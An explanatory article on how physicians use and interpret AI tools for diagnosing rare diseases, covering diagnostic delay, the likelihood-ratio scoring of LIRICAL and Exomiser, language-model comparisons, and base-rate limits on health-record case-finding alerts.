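# AI diagnosis of rare diseases: how physicians interpret, check and explain a model's recommendation

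## Rare disease diagnosis and the AI tools physicians use

Europe defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. The United States sets the limit at 200,000 patients nationwide, according to Batista, Valente and colleagues (2026) in *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, about 80% of them genetic, and over 300 million people have one, according to Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*.

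Physicians often diagnose rare diseases late, and artificial intelligence (AI) tools are one attempt to shorten the delay. A tool takes a patient's symptoms, photographs, DNA data or clinical notes and lists diseases that might fit. The physician then has to decide whether to accept any of these suggestions and what to tell the patient.

### Why the diagnosis comes late

Kabuki syndrome, a genetic condition that affects growth, learning and facial appearance, occurs in about 1 in 32,000 people, according to *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen family doctors with 2,000 patients each would together expect to have one patient with it, and most will retire without seeing a case. Rare diseases taken together are fairly common, however. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues,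 2024) puts their prevalence at 3.5% to 5.9% of the population. That is at least 70 of each doctor's 2,000 patients, so the doctor sees rare diseases regularly but almost never sees the same one twice.

Specialists have the same problem to a lesser degree. Javanmardi, Waikel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosing rare bone diseases* that there are over 700 known rare bone diseases, and that even an expert may have seen only a limited number of patients. In 2024 they surveyed 103 professionals in the field, most with more than ten years' experience, and 86 called it somewhat or extremely difficult to tell the diseases apart on X-rays. The question allowed them to exclude conditions with highly characteristic features.

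Rare diseases also share many features. Delayed development, short stature, seizures, low muscle tone and muscle weakness are the most common features in the Brazilian records that de Oliveira, Broch and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Rare diseases in Brazil*. Each occurs in many diseases, and some often occur without any disease (a short child may just have short parents). When the signs affect different organs, a patient may see a different specialist for each and receive several partial diagnoses that nobody connects, as clinicians describe in Live Science's *'The right diagnosis is unbelievably powerful'*. Faye and colleagues found shorter delays in diagnosis when symptoms began suddenly and needed urgent care, and longer delays when symptoms came and went.

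### How long patients wait

Faye and colleagues report a mean of 4.7 years from first symptom to confirmed diagnosis in Europe. Their online questionnaire ran from March to June 2022 and reached people through a standing patient panel, patient organisations and social media. The analysis covers 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 countries. The mean is a bit misleading on its own because very long waits pull it up. Half the respondents had a diagnosis within about nine months, while a quarter waited more than five years.

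Most of the wait came after the patient had first seen a doctor. On average, patients waited about 5 months between their first symptom and first medical contact, then another 4.3 years for a diagnosis. About 22% saw at least eight professionals before being diagnosed. At least one misdiagnosis was reported by 73%, though the survey's figure also includes patients whose symptoms were neglected or attributed to psychological causes.

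That sample included only people who had eventually received a diagnosis, which distorts the trend over time. Respondents diagnosed before 2000 had waited 2.5 years on average, while those diagnosed from 2015 to 2019 had waited 5.5. New tests can raise the average by finally giving an answer to people who have waited for decades, so the increase doesn't show that diagnosis got slower. Faye and colleagues warn against using their figure to track progress.

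Studies using other methods report different diagnostic delays. De Oliveira and colleagues used medical records from centres across Brazil, adding interviews for later patients, and found a mean delay of 6.21 years and a median of 2.94 among 5,984 people. The mean ranged from 2 years for achondroplasia, a form of short stature that is usually easy to see, to 16.4 years for hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* reports a mean of 3.4 years for 7,909 patients in southern Italy, 46% of whom waited more than a year. Live Science reports that diagnosis in the United States takes five to seven years and involves 12 specialists. El Espectador's *Pacientes con enfermedades raras esperan, en promedio, 25 meses* reports the lowest of these figures, 21 months, from a study of 42 diseases in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico supported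 by two drug companies.

Both the six-year and the 21-month figures include Brazil, so the choice of diseases and the way a study finds its patients can evidently matter as much as the health system does. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that diagnosis takes a few years on average, but under a year for many patients. A minority wait far longer. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 16 of 115 respondents had waited more than ten years.

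### One child's route to a diagnosis

A hypothetical two-year-old girl has Kabuki syndrome, but nobody has recognised it yet. She is small, floppy and late to talk. Her family doctor refers her to a paediatrician, who orders blood tests and asks to see her again in six months.

AI software could read a patient's notes as they accumulate and flag that a rare disease might explain them before anyone has thought of one. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this retrospectively on 113 patients with confirmed rare diseases. They gave their model RaDaR, which reads and writes ordinary text, each patient's notes visit by visit and let it name up to ten diseases each time. In 61% of cases, RaDaR named the right disease before the physicians first recorded suspecting it. The average gain was 1.87 months.

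That is a small part of the delay. On average, 46 months passed between these patients' first symptom and suspicion, 40 of them before the patients reached the hospitals whose notes the model read. Every patient in the test had a rare disease, so the result cannot show how often such software would raise a false alarm for a child who is small but healthy. The number of false alarms per true case depends on the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people tested. If 1 in 32,000 children tested had Kabuki syndrome, software that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 healthy children would produce about 32 false alarms for each true case.

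Suppose the paediatrician refers the girl to a clinical geneticist. She may wait months to be seen. In *The 2019 US medical genetics workforce*, a survey of 491 clinical geneticists, 39% of non-emergency patients waited over three months for a first appointment. The geneticist examines her and records her phenotype (her observable features, such as her height and the shape of her eyes). So that software can use the phenotype, the geneticist can code each feature as a term from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary in which low muscle tone is "Hypotonia", HP:0001252.

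A tool can now compare her HPO terms with the known features of diseases, or her photograph with the faces of earlier patients, and return a list of candidate diseases ranked by score, with, say, Kabuki syndrome first and Noonan syndrome second. Developers grade such lists by Recall@k, the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k suggestions. When Zhao and colleagues tested their 2025 system DeepRare on HPO terms alone, the correct disease came first in an average of 57% of cases (Recall@1) and was in the top three in an average of 65% (Recall@3). These averages describe the tool's performance over many patients, so they can't show whether the first disease on this girl's list is correct.

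Geneticists differ in when they use AI tools. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025), in *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, interviewed 15 geneticists in Germany about Face2Gene, which suggests syndromes from facial photographs. Nine used it before genetic testing to form a first impression, four used it alongside the test, and three sometimes used it afterwards to describe a case or assess a genetic result. Some varied when they used it, and most said they used it less when short of time. One geneticist said, "We would never make a diagnosis based on this alone without molecular correlation."

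The molecular part is usually exome sequencing, a test that reads the protein-coding stretches of nearly all the girl's genes. It finds tens of thousands of variants, places where her DNA differs from a reference sequence. One might be a single changed letter in *KMT2D*, the gene mutated in most cases of Kabuki syndrome. Nearly all the others are harmless, so software ranks the variants, typically by how badly each would damage its gene and how well that gene's diseases match her HPO terms. Specialists then classify the top few under the ACMG/AMP criteria, a standard set of rules.

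Genetic data also make a large difference to a model's suggestions. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepRare exome data along with the HPO terms for 168 cases from a Shanghai hospital, its Recall@1 rose from 39.9% to 69.1%. Physicians may use AI without opening an AI tool, because the ranking often happens out of their sight. In Taiwan, for example, laboratories have built AI ranking of variants into clinical exome and genome testing, according to *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence*.

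Another child's exome might show nothing. But the data stay on file, and researchers describe about 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year, according to a figure cited by Zhao and colleagues. Software can recheck the stored data against this new knowledge, without another blood sample, and alert the clinic when a variant that had no known significance three years ago has since been linked to a disease.

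### What a physician can ask about a suggestion

When the facial tool puts Kabuki syndrome at the top of the girl's list, with a probability of 80%, the geneticist might want to know how the model works, why it picked Kabuki syndrome for this child, or whether she actually has it. People often confuse these questions, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A model's interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how it reaches its output. It is high for a checklist that adds up points and very low for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Even partial knowledge of a model's design and training can be useful. Wenderott and colleagues note that DeepGestalt, one of the algorithms behind Face2Gene, sorts faces into 300 syndromes. A physician who knows this will realize that it cannot name a disease outside those 300, even when the patient's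 face is typical of that disease.

An explanation here means anything that comes with a prediction to give the reason for it. It may be a paragraph of written reasons, a few similar past patients, or a saliency map, which is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction (the girl's eyes in red, her chin in blue). An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. If a language model writes "Kabuki syndrome, because of the long eye openings and low muscle tone", a geneticist would find that plausible. But if the model got the name from the words "query Kabuki" in the referral letter, the explanation is unfaithful, and the physician has mistaken a colleague's guess, repeated by the model, for a second opinion.

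A faithful explanation of the model's prediction doesn't establish whether the girl has Kabuki syndrome, because the prediction can still be wrong. Sümer and colleagues showed geneticists 18 faces along with a neural network's predictions, and deliberately included faces that the network had misclassified. One group also got saliency maps for both the correct and incorrect predictions. To confirm or rule out the diagnosis, a physician needs evidence from outside the model, above all a genetic result that accounts for the child's features.

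The "80%" also indicates how likely the diagnosis is to be correct, but only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of every 100 children to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns 80%, about 80 have the disease, though the geneticist cannot tell from the figure which ones.

Trust is a physician's attitude toward a tool, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the physician follows, adapts or rejects the tool's advice. A geneticist may say in a survey that she distrusts the software and still order the test it suggests. Overreliance, or automation bias, means following wrong advice, as when a physician drops a correct diagnosis of Noonan syndrome because the tool ranked Kabuki syndrome higher.

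Physicians seem to want more than proof of accuracy. Javanmardi and colleagues asked the bone specialists they surveyed how much explainability would matter if trials had already confirmed that the algorithms were accurate, and 51 of 103 still called it very or extremely important. The question did not distinguish between explaining how a model works and explaining why it made a given suggestion, so it is hard to know which the specialists wanted.

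### How many geneticists use these tools

Iskrov, Raycheva and colleagues (2024), in *Are the European reference networks for rare diseases ready*, surveyed members of the European Reference Networks, which link specialist centres for rare diseases across Europe. They collected 423 responses between April and September 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT. About half of respondents gave their own knowledge of machine learning the lowest rating on a five-point scale, and around 60% had never used it in clinical practice. Only 14 people claimed extensive experience. The most common specialties were paediatrics, nephrology and endocrinology, so this is a survey of rare disease physicians in general more than of geneticists.

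Berkstresser, Ledgister Hanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*, surveyed 215 genetics clinicians and trainees in the United States from October 2023 to June 2024. Of these, 51.2% reported little or no knowledge of AI in clinical genetics, and 1.9% called their knowledge extensive. About a third had received some training in it.

At the start of the survey, 51.6% of the clinicians said they never used AI in the clinic. After they read short descriptions of common applications and answered the same question again, 75.8% reported at least some use. The descriptions had changed their idea of what counts as AI, not their practice. When asked about particular applications, 62.1% said they had used genomic test results that AI helped to produce, and 54.9% had used facial diagnostic tools. Between 11% and 13% had used each of the other applications, including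 language models. Any survey that simply asks geneticists whether they use AI will probably underestimate how many do.

Confidence in the tools did not closely match knowledge of them. Among genetic counselors, who guide families through testing and its results, 84.6% agreed that AI gives reliable outputs, compared with 51.9% of medical geneticists. Yet the counselors were more likely to say they knew too little about AI in genetics (85.9% compared with 67.9%).

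Language models have since become more common in the clinic, at least among genetic counselors. Daley, Griswold and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, surveyed 160 counselors and 57 students in North America from October 2024 to April 2025. Of the counselors, 31.9% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT in their clinical work, and 60.9% said they knew little or nothing about using them this way. Only 15% of the counselors the team contacted replied, and people interested in chatbots may have been more likely to respond. The most common clinical uses were writing text and looking up medical topics, rather than asking a model to diagnose a patient.

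## Tools that score diseases from symptoms, genes and health records

Laboratories had software for ranking genetic diseases well before ChatGPT. Two free programs, Exomiser and LIRICAL, came out in 2014 and 2020. Each takes a patient's HPO terms, usually with the variants from an exome, and returns a ranked list. LIRICAL shows the physician how each finding affected the result in much more detail than Exomiser does. Other programs are used earlier, to search the health records of people whom nobody yet suspects of having a rare disease.

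### How LIRICAL weighs a finding

Doctors have long used likelihood ratios to interpret laboratory tests. A likelihood ratio is how often a result occurs in people with a disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. If 80% of patients with a disease have a finding and 0.2% of other patients do, the ratio is 400. A ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. In *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020) applied the method to rare diseases by treating each HPO term as a test result.

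For each of about 7,600 diseases, LIRICAL looks up how often people with the disease have each of the new patient's features, using frequencies from published reports. In neurofibromatosis type 1, for example, 19 of 437 patients had seizures, so the frequency is about 4%. Where nobody has recorded a frequency, LIRICAL uses 100%, which can make a poorly studied disease look like a better match than it is.

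The program also needs each feature's frequency among people without the disease. Nobody has counted 13,000 features in the general population, so LIRICAL uses patients with other genetic diseases as the comparison group. Suppose a feature occurs in every patient with the disease, in every patient with 13 of the other 7,622 diseases, and in nobody else. The comparison frequency is 13 in 7,622, or 0.17%, and the ratio is about 586. This comparison group suits a genetics clinic, where the question is usually which disease a patient has, but not the assessment of a healthy child who is short only because the parents are.

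A doctor's terms often differ from those in the database, and *LIRICAL's Phenotype Score*, from the Jackson Laboratory, lists the rules for handling mismatches. If the doctor's term is more specific than the database's, LIRICAL divides the frequency among the more specific terms. For example, if a disease causes fainting in 72% of patients, each of the three listed kinds of fainting gets 24%. A feature in an organ system that the disease is not known to affect gets a ratio of 1/100, so one such finding can cut the disease's odds a hundredfold. A feature that experts have explicitly ruled out gets 1/1,000. The developers chose these two values by judgment.

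If the patient's exome has been sequenced, LIRICAL also calculates a likelihood ratio for the gene. The ratio is high when the patient has as many harmful-looking variants in the gene as the disease requires and such variants are rare in the population. For a disease that needs only one faulty copy of a gene, it can reach about 36,800. In *TTN*, where many healthy people carry harmful-looking variants, finding one can give a ratio of 1. LIRICAL normally drops a disease when its gene has no suspicious variant. Because sequencing misses some variants, a broader setting keeps the disease on the list with a penalty (1/20 if one faulty copy is enough).

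LIRICAL then multiplies all the ratios and combines the product with a starting probability. Since every finding is a separate factor, the program can draw each one as a bar whose length depends on the logarithm of its ratio. The bar points right if the finding supports the disease and left if it counts against it. These bars are a faithful explanation because they show the ratios that LIRICAL multiplied, but they don't show whether those ratios are correct.

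Robinson and colleagues demonstrate this on a published patient with ataxia-pancytopenia syndrome, which affects movement and the blood. They entered five typical features, added severe short-sightedness as a distraction, and inserted a suitable variant into an otherwise normal exome. The syndrome ranked first, at 99.8% probability. A form of spinocerebellar ataxia ranked second, at 3.2%, partly because it only approximately matched one feature, misjudged reaching movements. A physician can redo the last step by hand. The ratios for the syndrome multiply to about 4.4 million, and dividing by the number of diseases gives odds of about 580 to 1, or 99.8%.

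### A worked example

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 50,000 of the patients a clinic tests. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A boy has fused wrist bones, which are 400 times as common with the disease as without it, and a cleft palate, which is 30 times as common.

Ratios multiply odds, so the physician first turns the base rate into odds of 1 to 49,999. Multiplying by 400 and then by 30 gives 0.24 to 1. She then divides 0.24 by 1.24 to get a probability of about 19%.

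Then a heart scan comes back normal. In this disease, 90% of patients have a heart defect, compared with 5% of the other patients. So 10% of patients with the disease have a normal heart, compared with 95% of the others, a ratio of 0.105 (10 divided by 95).

| Finding | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 49,999 | 0.002% |
| Fused wrist bones | 400 | 0.008 to 1 | 0.8% |
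| Cleft palate | 30 | 0.24 to 1 | 19% |
| No heart defect | 0.105 | 0.025 to 1 | 2.5% |

Before the heart scan, the physician would check the wrist X-ray first because its ratio is by far the largest. If someone has misread the X-ray, the cleft palate alone gives the disease a probability of only 0.06%. After the scan, she would check the heart finding first, because an error there would put the disease back at 19%. An error in the X-ray would only make an already unlikely disease less likely. If nobody actually did a scan, and "no heart defect" in the record means only that no one heard a murmur, she should delete the term.

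Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that one finding does not make another more or less likely among patients who have the disease, or among those who don't. If the boy's second finding had been stiff wrists instead of a cleft palate, again with a ratio of 30, it would have added almost nothing to the X-ray finding, because fused wrist bones make wrists stiff whatever caused the fusion. Multiplying the ratios would still give 19%, but the correct probability would be close to 0.8%.

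LIRICAL treats all findings as independent, but real lists of HPO terms often describe the same problem more than once. The ataxia-pancytopenia patient's features included poor coordination, slurred speech, misjudged movements and a shrunken cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Damage to the cerebellum can cause the first three, so the 99.8% probability partly comes from counting one problem four times. This probably distorts the ranking less than the probability, because it also raises the scores of other diseases of the cerebellum.

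Laboratories can also double-count evidence after the program has finished. In *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities*, LIRICAL gave a disease gene, *ARID1B*, a probability of 96% from seven HPO terms and an exome, and the researchers took this as further evidence that the patient's variant was harmful. But LIRICAL's calculation already included a prediction of how harmful the variant was.

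### The starting probability

LIRICAL gives every disease the same starting probability, or prior. In 2020 this was 1 in 7,596, because the database contained 7,596 diseases. With that prior instead of 1 in 50,000, the boy's wrist and palate findings would give a probability of 61% rather than 19%, and his normal heart would lower it to 14% rather than 2.5%. Because the same findings can give such different probabilities, a physician who sees "61%" needs to know which prior the tool used.

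LIRICAL gives every disease the same prior, 1 in 7,596, which is too low for some diseases and too high for others. Kabuki syndrome affects 1 in 32,000 people. If 5% of people have a rare disease, about 1 in 1,600 of them have Kabuki syndrome, nearly five times LIRICAL's prior. For a disease known in only a dozen families, the prior is much too high. Robinson and colleagues defend the equal prior for large sequencing projects because they suspect that doctors recognise the more common genetic diseases without sequencing, which would leave these projects with a larger share of patients who have the rarer ones. For general care, they suggest using real prevalence data.

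Some of the same researchers later built ClintLR, a program with a slider that lets the physician raise the prior for a chosen group of diseases (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024). In *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, they point out that a clinic for skeletal diseases sees far more skeletal disease than an equal prior for every disease implies. A slider setting of 5 makes each disease in the group about six times as likely as before, and 20 makes it about 21 times as likely.

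In simulations with 787 published cases, the researchers always raised the prior for a group of diseases that included the right answer, and the correct disease moved up the list at every setting they tried. These simulations did not test wrong hunches, which the researchers acknowledge can push the correct disease down. They advise users who find no good candidate to try several settings, including zero. A physician also needs to remember that she used the slider when she interprets the results. If she suspects a skeletal disease, raises the prior for skeletal diseases and finds one at the top, the program has not independently confirmed her suspicion.

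### How Exomiser scores a gene

Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization*, describe version 12 of Exomiser and test it on 134 patients with inherited retinal diseases. The program first discards variants that are too common, or of the wrong type, to explain a rare disease. This left an average of 474 variants in 358 genes per patient.

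Exomiser gives each remaining variant a variant score and each gene a phenotype score, both between 0 and 1. It calculates the variant score by multiplying a number for how rare the variant is by a number for how damaging other software predicts it to be. The phenotype score measures how closely the patient's HPO terms resemble what researchers know about the gene. Exomiser compares the terms with human diseases, with mice and zebrafish that have a fault in the same gene, and with the effects of faults in genes whose proteins interact with this one. It keeps the best match. According to Genomics England, which uses Exomiser in its rare disease pipeline, the weight of an inexact match depends on how far apart the two terms are in the HPO and on how common the shared feature is.

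A formula then combines the two scores. In version 12, the formula was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for separating two groups, which the developers fitted to 10,000 disease-causing and 10,000 harmless variants. One of the 134 patients had Usher syndrome type II, which damages hearing and sight. The patient's two variants in the gene *USH2A* scored 1.0 and 0.849, averaging 0.924, and the phenotype score was 0.780. The formula combined these into 0.965, and *USH2A* ranked first.

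A physician can see from an Exomiser result whether a gene ranks high because of the DNA, the symptoms or both. She can also open the phenotype match to see which disease or animal it came from and which terms Exomiser paired. In an example from Exomiser's guide *Interpreting the Results*, the gene *MUC6* ranks seventh with a combined score of 0.753. Most geneticists would not pursue it, because its phenotype score came entirely from mice with short digits, and the fault in those mice was in a neighbouring gene.

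She cannot tell from Exomiser's score how much each symptom contributed. LIRICAL shows a bar for low muscle tone, but Exomiser combines all the terms into a single similarity score, which its formula then uses. To find out how much low muscle tone mattered, she would have to delete the term and run Exomiser again.

A score of 0.965 also doesn't mean that the patient has a 96.5% chance of having Usher syndrome. Half the variants used to build the formula caused disease, while a real patient has hundreds of candidate variants and usually only one or two that matter. In the guide's example, the top two genes score 0.998 and 0.869. Their scores and that of *MUC6* add up to 2.6, even though very likely only one gene explains the patient's features.

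The scores also change between versions. Exomiser's combined score now includes a third component, the estimated probability that the variant is harmful under the ACMG/AMP criteria, and its developers have refitted the formula to solved cases from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project. In one table in the guide, a gene with a phenotype score of 0.503 and a variant score of 0.995 has a combined score of 0.400. The next gene has almost the same two scores, 0.506 and 0.986, but a combined score of 0.027, presumably because of the third component. *MUC6* also had similar phenotype and variant scores, but its combined score of 0.753 appears in a table that seems to come from an older version. A laboratory that used to review every gene scoring above 0.7 would need a new threshold.

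### Why the top of the list can still be wrong

The top score in a ranked list of genes means only that this gene fits the patient better than the other candidates do. Robinson and colleagues put the success rate of genomic testing at about 40% across many conditions, so for most patients the top gene is probably not the cause, or at least nobody can show that it is.

LIRICAL's output is meant to be a probability, which is more useful than a rank in one respect, because a physician who sees that the best candidate got only 2% can tell that the program has found no good match. But LIRICAL calculates each disease's probability separately, using a ratio that compares the disease with the average of all the others. The probabilities therefore need not add up to 100%, and two diseases that closely resemble each other can both look nearly certain. In a simulated patient with Marfan syndrome, which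 affects the skeleton, eyes and aorta, the program gave Marfan syndrome 100% and a related disease of the same gene 99%.

No one has shown in these tests that the probabilities are well calibrated, either. Robinson and colleagues ran LIRICAL on 384 published cases after inserting each patient's disease-causing variants into an otherwise normal exome. The correct disease got an average probability of 67%, but this average doesn't measure how often diagnoses with a high probability are correct. It fell to 29% when the researchers removed the disease-causing variants and to 3% when they replaced all the HPO terms with random ones. LIRICAL evidently needs both the variants and the HPO terms to assign a high probability, which is reassuring.

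LIRICAL makes its calculation visible with little loss of accuracy. It ranked the correct gene first in 80.7% of the 384 cases, compared with 77.3% for Exomiser. On 116 solved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, the figures were 60.3% for LIRICAL and 64.6% for Exomiser, though Exomiser had already been part of the project's diagnostic process, which may have favoured it. Several researchers worked on both programs, so the comparison was not between rival teams.

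### What happens when the HPO terms are wrong

Both programs depend heavily on the HPO terms that users enter. With these terms, Exomiser ranked the correct variants first in 74% of the 134 patients with retinal disease and in the top five in 94%. Using the same patients' DNA without the terms, it ranked them first in 3% and in the top five in 27%.

The terms Cipriani and colleagues used to describe patients were also tidier than most. Three eye specialists wrote a fixed list of one to six terms for each clinical diagnosis, and every patient with that diagnosis got the same list, regardless of their own features. In practice, a busy doctor enters what she has noticed and has time to type.

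Even these lists sometimes failed, including in two cases where the doctors had made no mistake. One patient had achromatopsia, a severe form of colour blindness, and an abnormal electrical test of the retina. The database entry for the disease linked to the responsible gene, *POC1B*, had the vaguer term "abnormality of color vision", which matched the first finding only moderately, and nothing that matched the second, so the gene ranked ninth. In another patient, the correct gene ranked 39th. The patient had two faulty copies, but the database that Exomiser checked listed the disease as needing one, so the program halved the phenotype score. A second database did list the form that needs two.

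Vague terms reduce accuracy gradually. If a geneticist codes the two-year-old with Kabuki syndrome as having "abnormal muscle tone" instead of "hypotonia", more diseases match and the likelihood ratio falls. Robinson and colleagues simulated this by replacing every term in their 384 cases with one two levels more general and adding two random terms. The average probability of the correct disease fell from 67% to 50%. Leaving out a distinctive feature, such as the girl's long eye openings, can reduce accuracy more, because short stature and low muscle tone alone fit many diseases.

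Doctors often don't record which features a patient doesn't have. LIRICAL can use this information, and a single absent feature can matter a lot when it separates two similar diseases. In one of Robinson and colleagues' cases, removing the record of one absent feature cut the probability of the correct disease from 92.4% to 1.2%.

*Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* (2023) reports that LIRICAL matched patients to diseases better after specialists had added and corrected terms for these conditions. *CAVaLRi* (2024) describes a program that adapts LIRICAL to the long lists of terms that software can extract from clinical notes. It keeps LIRICAL's likelihood ratios but learns from data how much weight to give the symptoms, the patient's variants and the pattern of those variants in the family.

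### Comparisons with language models

Language models can read clinical notes directly, without someone first converting them to codes. Chen and colleagues tested their model RaDaR with either full hospital records or only the HPO terms. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the correct disease was among its first five suggestions in 66.9% of cases with the full records and 35.1% with the terms alone. At two other hospitals, the share fell from 72.6% to 28.6% and from 84.1% to 55.6%. Some of the loss may be specific to RaDaR, because they trained it on free text. But in individual cases, they also found that coding had introduced errors and dropped important details.

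Tests that use only HPO terms should favour the older phenotype-based tools. In a 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues ran the language model RaDaR on one of the largest such tests, a set of 5,213 cases from Reese and colleagues. RaDaR included the correct disease in its first five suggestions in 48.2% of cases, more than any other language model or phenotype-based tool they compared. On RareBench, a set of 1,196 cases, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss reached 55.0% and RaDaR 53.9%, and both beat all the phenotype-based tools. The comparison included only open language models, and stronger closed models existed by late 2026. Older results in which Exomiser or LIRICAL beats a language model are therefore a poor guide to how they compare now.

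These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the older tools because they leave out genetic data. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* tested Exomiser with random variants and ignored its variant scores, in order to compare only the matching of symptoms to genes. Genetic data matter a great deal to these programs. LIRICAL put the correct diagnosis in its top three in 43.7% of Robinson and colleagues' cases from symptoms alone, and the correct gene in its top three in 92.9% when it also had the exome. But even with genetic data, Exomiser fell behind DeepRare, a system built on language models. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 55.9% of the Shanghai cases, compared with 69.1% for DeepRare, as Solan (2026) reports in *Agentic AI system may improve rare disease diagnosis*.

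The older tools probably no longer give physicians the best-ranked list of diseases, but LIRICAL still has the advantage that physicians can check its arithmetic.

### Searching health records for patients nobody suspects

All of these programs depend on someone already suspecting a genetic disease. Software that searches health records is meant to work without that suspicion, which is much harder because so few of the patients in those records have a rare disease.

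Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people and a program searches the records of a million people. The program has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it doesn't flag 99% of those who don't. It would flag 90 of the 100 people with the disease, along with 1% of the 999,900 people without it, or 9,999. The program's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or about 1 in 112.

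The calculation is the same as LIRICAL's. An alert from this program is 90 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 90. That is strong evidence, but the odds of disease before an alert are only 1 to 9,999. For half the alerts to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%.

*The National*, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reports that iGenRARE, a system from Khalifa University, distinguished patients with rare diseases from other patients in American records with 91% accuracy. The system's first stage flags possible cases, and later stages rank diseases and suggest further tests. Of the 20,238 patients in the data, 5,067 (a quarter) had a rare disease, so a program that flagged nobody would have been about 75% accurate. iGenRARE did worse than that when it had only the first hospital visit to go on, with 68% accuracy. With two visits,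 its accuracy was 88%.

Accuracy combines missed cases and false alarms, and the newspaper does not report them separately. A system could reach 91% on these patients by catching every case and wrongly flagging 12% of the others, or by missing 36% of the cases and raising no false alarms. In a hospital where 1 in 100 patients had an undiagnosed rare disease, the first system would produce about 12 false alarms for each true one, while the second would produce no false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity were both 91%, about 77% of alerts would be correct in the test but only about 9% in that hospital. The project's leader, Aamna Al Shehhi, says the team next wants to run iGenRARE silently alongside doctors, without affecting care, to see how it performs.

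An earlier project in Oregon progressed to testing patients. Acute hepatic porphyria is a group of metabolic diseases that cause attacks of severe abdominal pain and nerve problems. About 1 in 100,000 people have symptoms and a diagnosis of the disease. In *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022) describe a model their team had trained on 205,571 health records, 30 of them from patients known to have the disease. The researchers read the records of the 100 highest-ranked patients without a diagnosis and found 22 with typical symptoms and no other explanation for them.

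They then offered these 22 people a urine test that costs about $70. Six had died or moved away, and the team could not trace their doctors. Of the 16 doctors it reached, three thought the test was inappropriate. More patients dropped out, and the seven who eventually took the test did not have porphyria.

The seven negative tests are disappointing, but they are weak evidence that the model does not work. Hersh and colleagues had estimated its average precision at 6%, 400 times better than picking records at random. If each of the seven patients had a 6% chance of having the disease, the chance that all seven would test negative was about 65%. If all 22 patients had taken the test, the chance that none would test positive would still have been roughly one in four. With so few patients, it is also hard to show that such a model works.

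A doctor can catch false alarms by reading each flagged record before anyone contacts the patient. Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, did this when they ran MendelScan on the records of 68,705 patients in British primary care. MendelScan looks for particular diseases and has grown to 42 algorithms for 34 rare diseases, according to *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (2026). Reading records costs much less than seeing patients, but it only works if the doctor can tell from the record alone that an alert is false.

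### ThinkRare and its 70%

ThinkRare, at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, applies expert-written rules to about 300,000 patient charts and flags children who may have an undiagnosed genetic disease of any kind. A clinician then decides whether to refer the child for genetic testing. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, August 2026) reported that ThinkRare had led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%.

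In February 2026, CHEO Research Institute (2026) announced that 41 children had been referred after an alert, and that 70% of those *with results* had a rare disease. The 70% is not the share of alerts that were right, because it leaves out children whose results were pending and those whom the program flagged but clinicians did not refer. If the August figure uses the same definition, 21 diagnoses at 70% would mean that about 30 children had results. The University of Ottawa's undated article *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids* gives 17 diagnoses and 71%, which implies about 24 children with results.

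Nobody has published how many children fall into that last group. The University of Ottawa puts the number of alerts at 5 to 10 a month. That would be 60 to 120 a year, more than the 41 referrals CHEO had counted in total by February. If the 21 diagnoses came from 120 alerts, about 1 in 6 alerts would have led to a diagnosis so far.

Even 1 in 6 would be far better than the 1 in 112 calculated earlier, and there are good reasons to expect this. According to the University of Ottawa article, 1 to 3% of children have a rare genetic disorder, so the base rate for any such disorder is at least 100 times that of a single disease affecting 1 in 10,000. ThinkRare also flags very few children. The article compares ThinkRare's 71% with a diagnosis rate of about a third among patients referred in the usual way. The comparison is reasonable because a clinician had decided in both groups that testing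 was worthwhile, but the 71% is based on about 24 children, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

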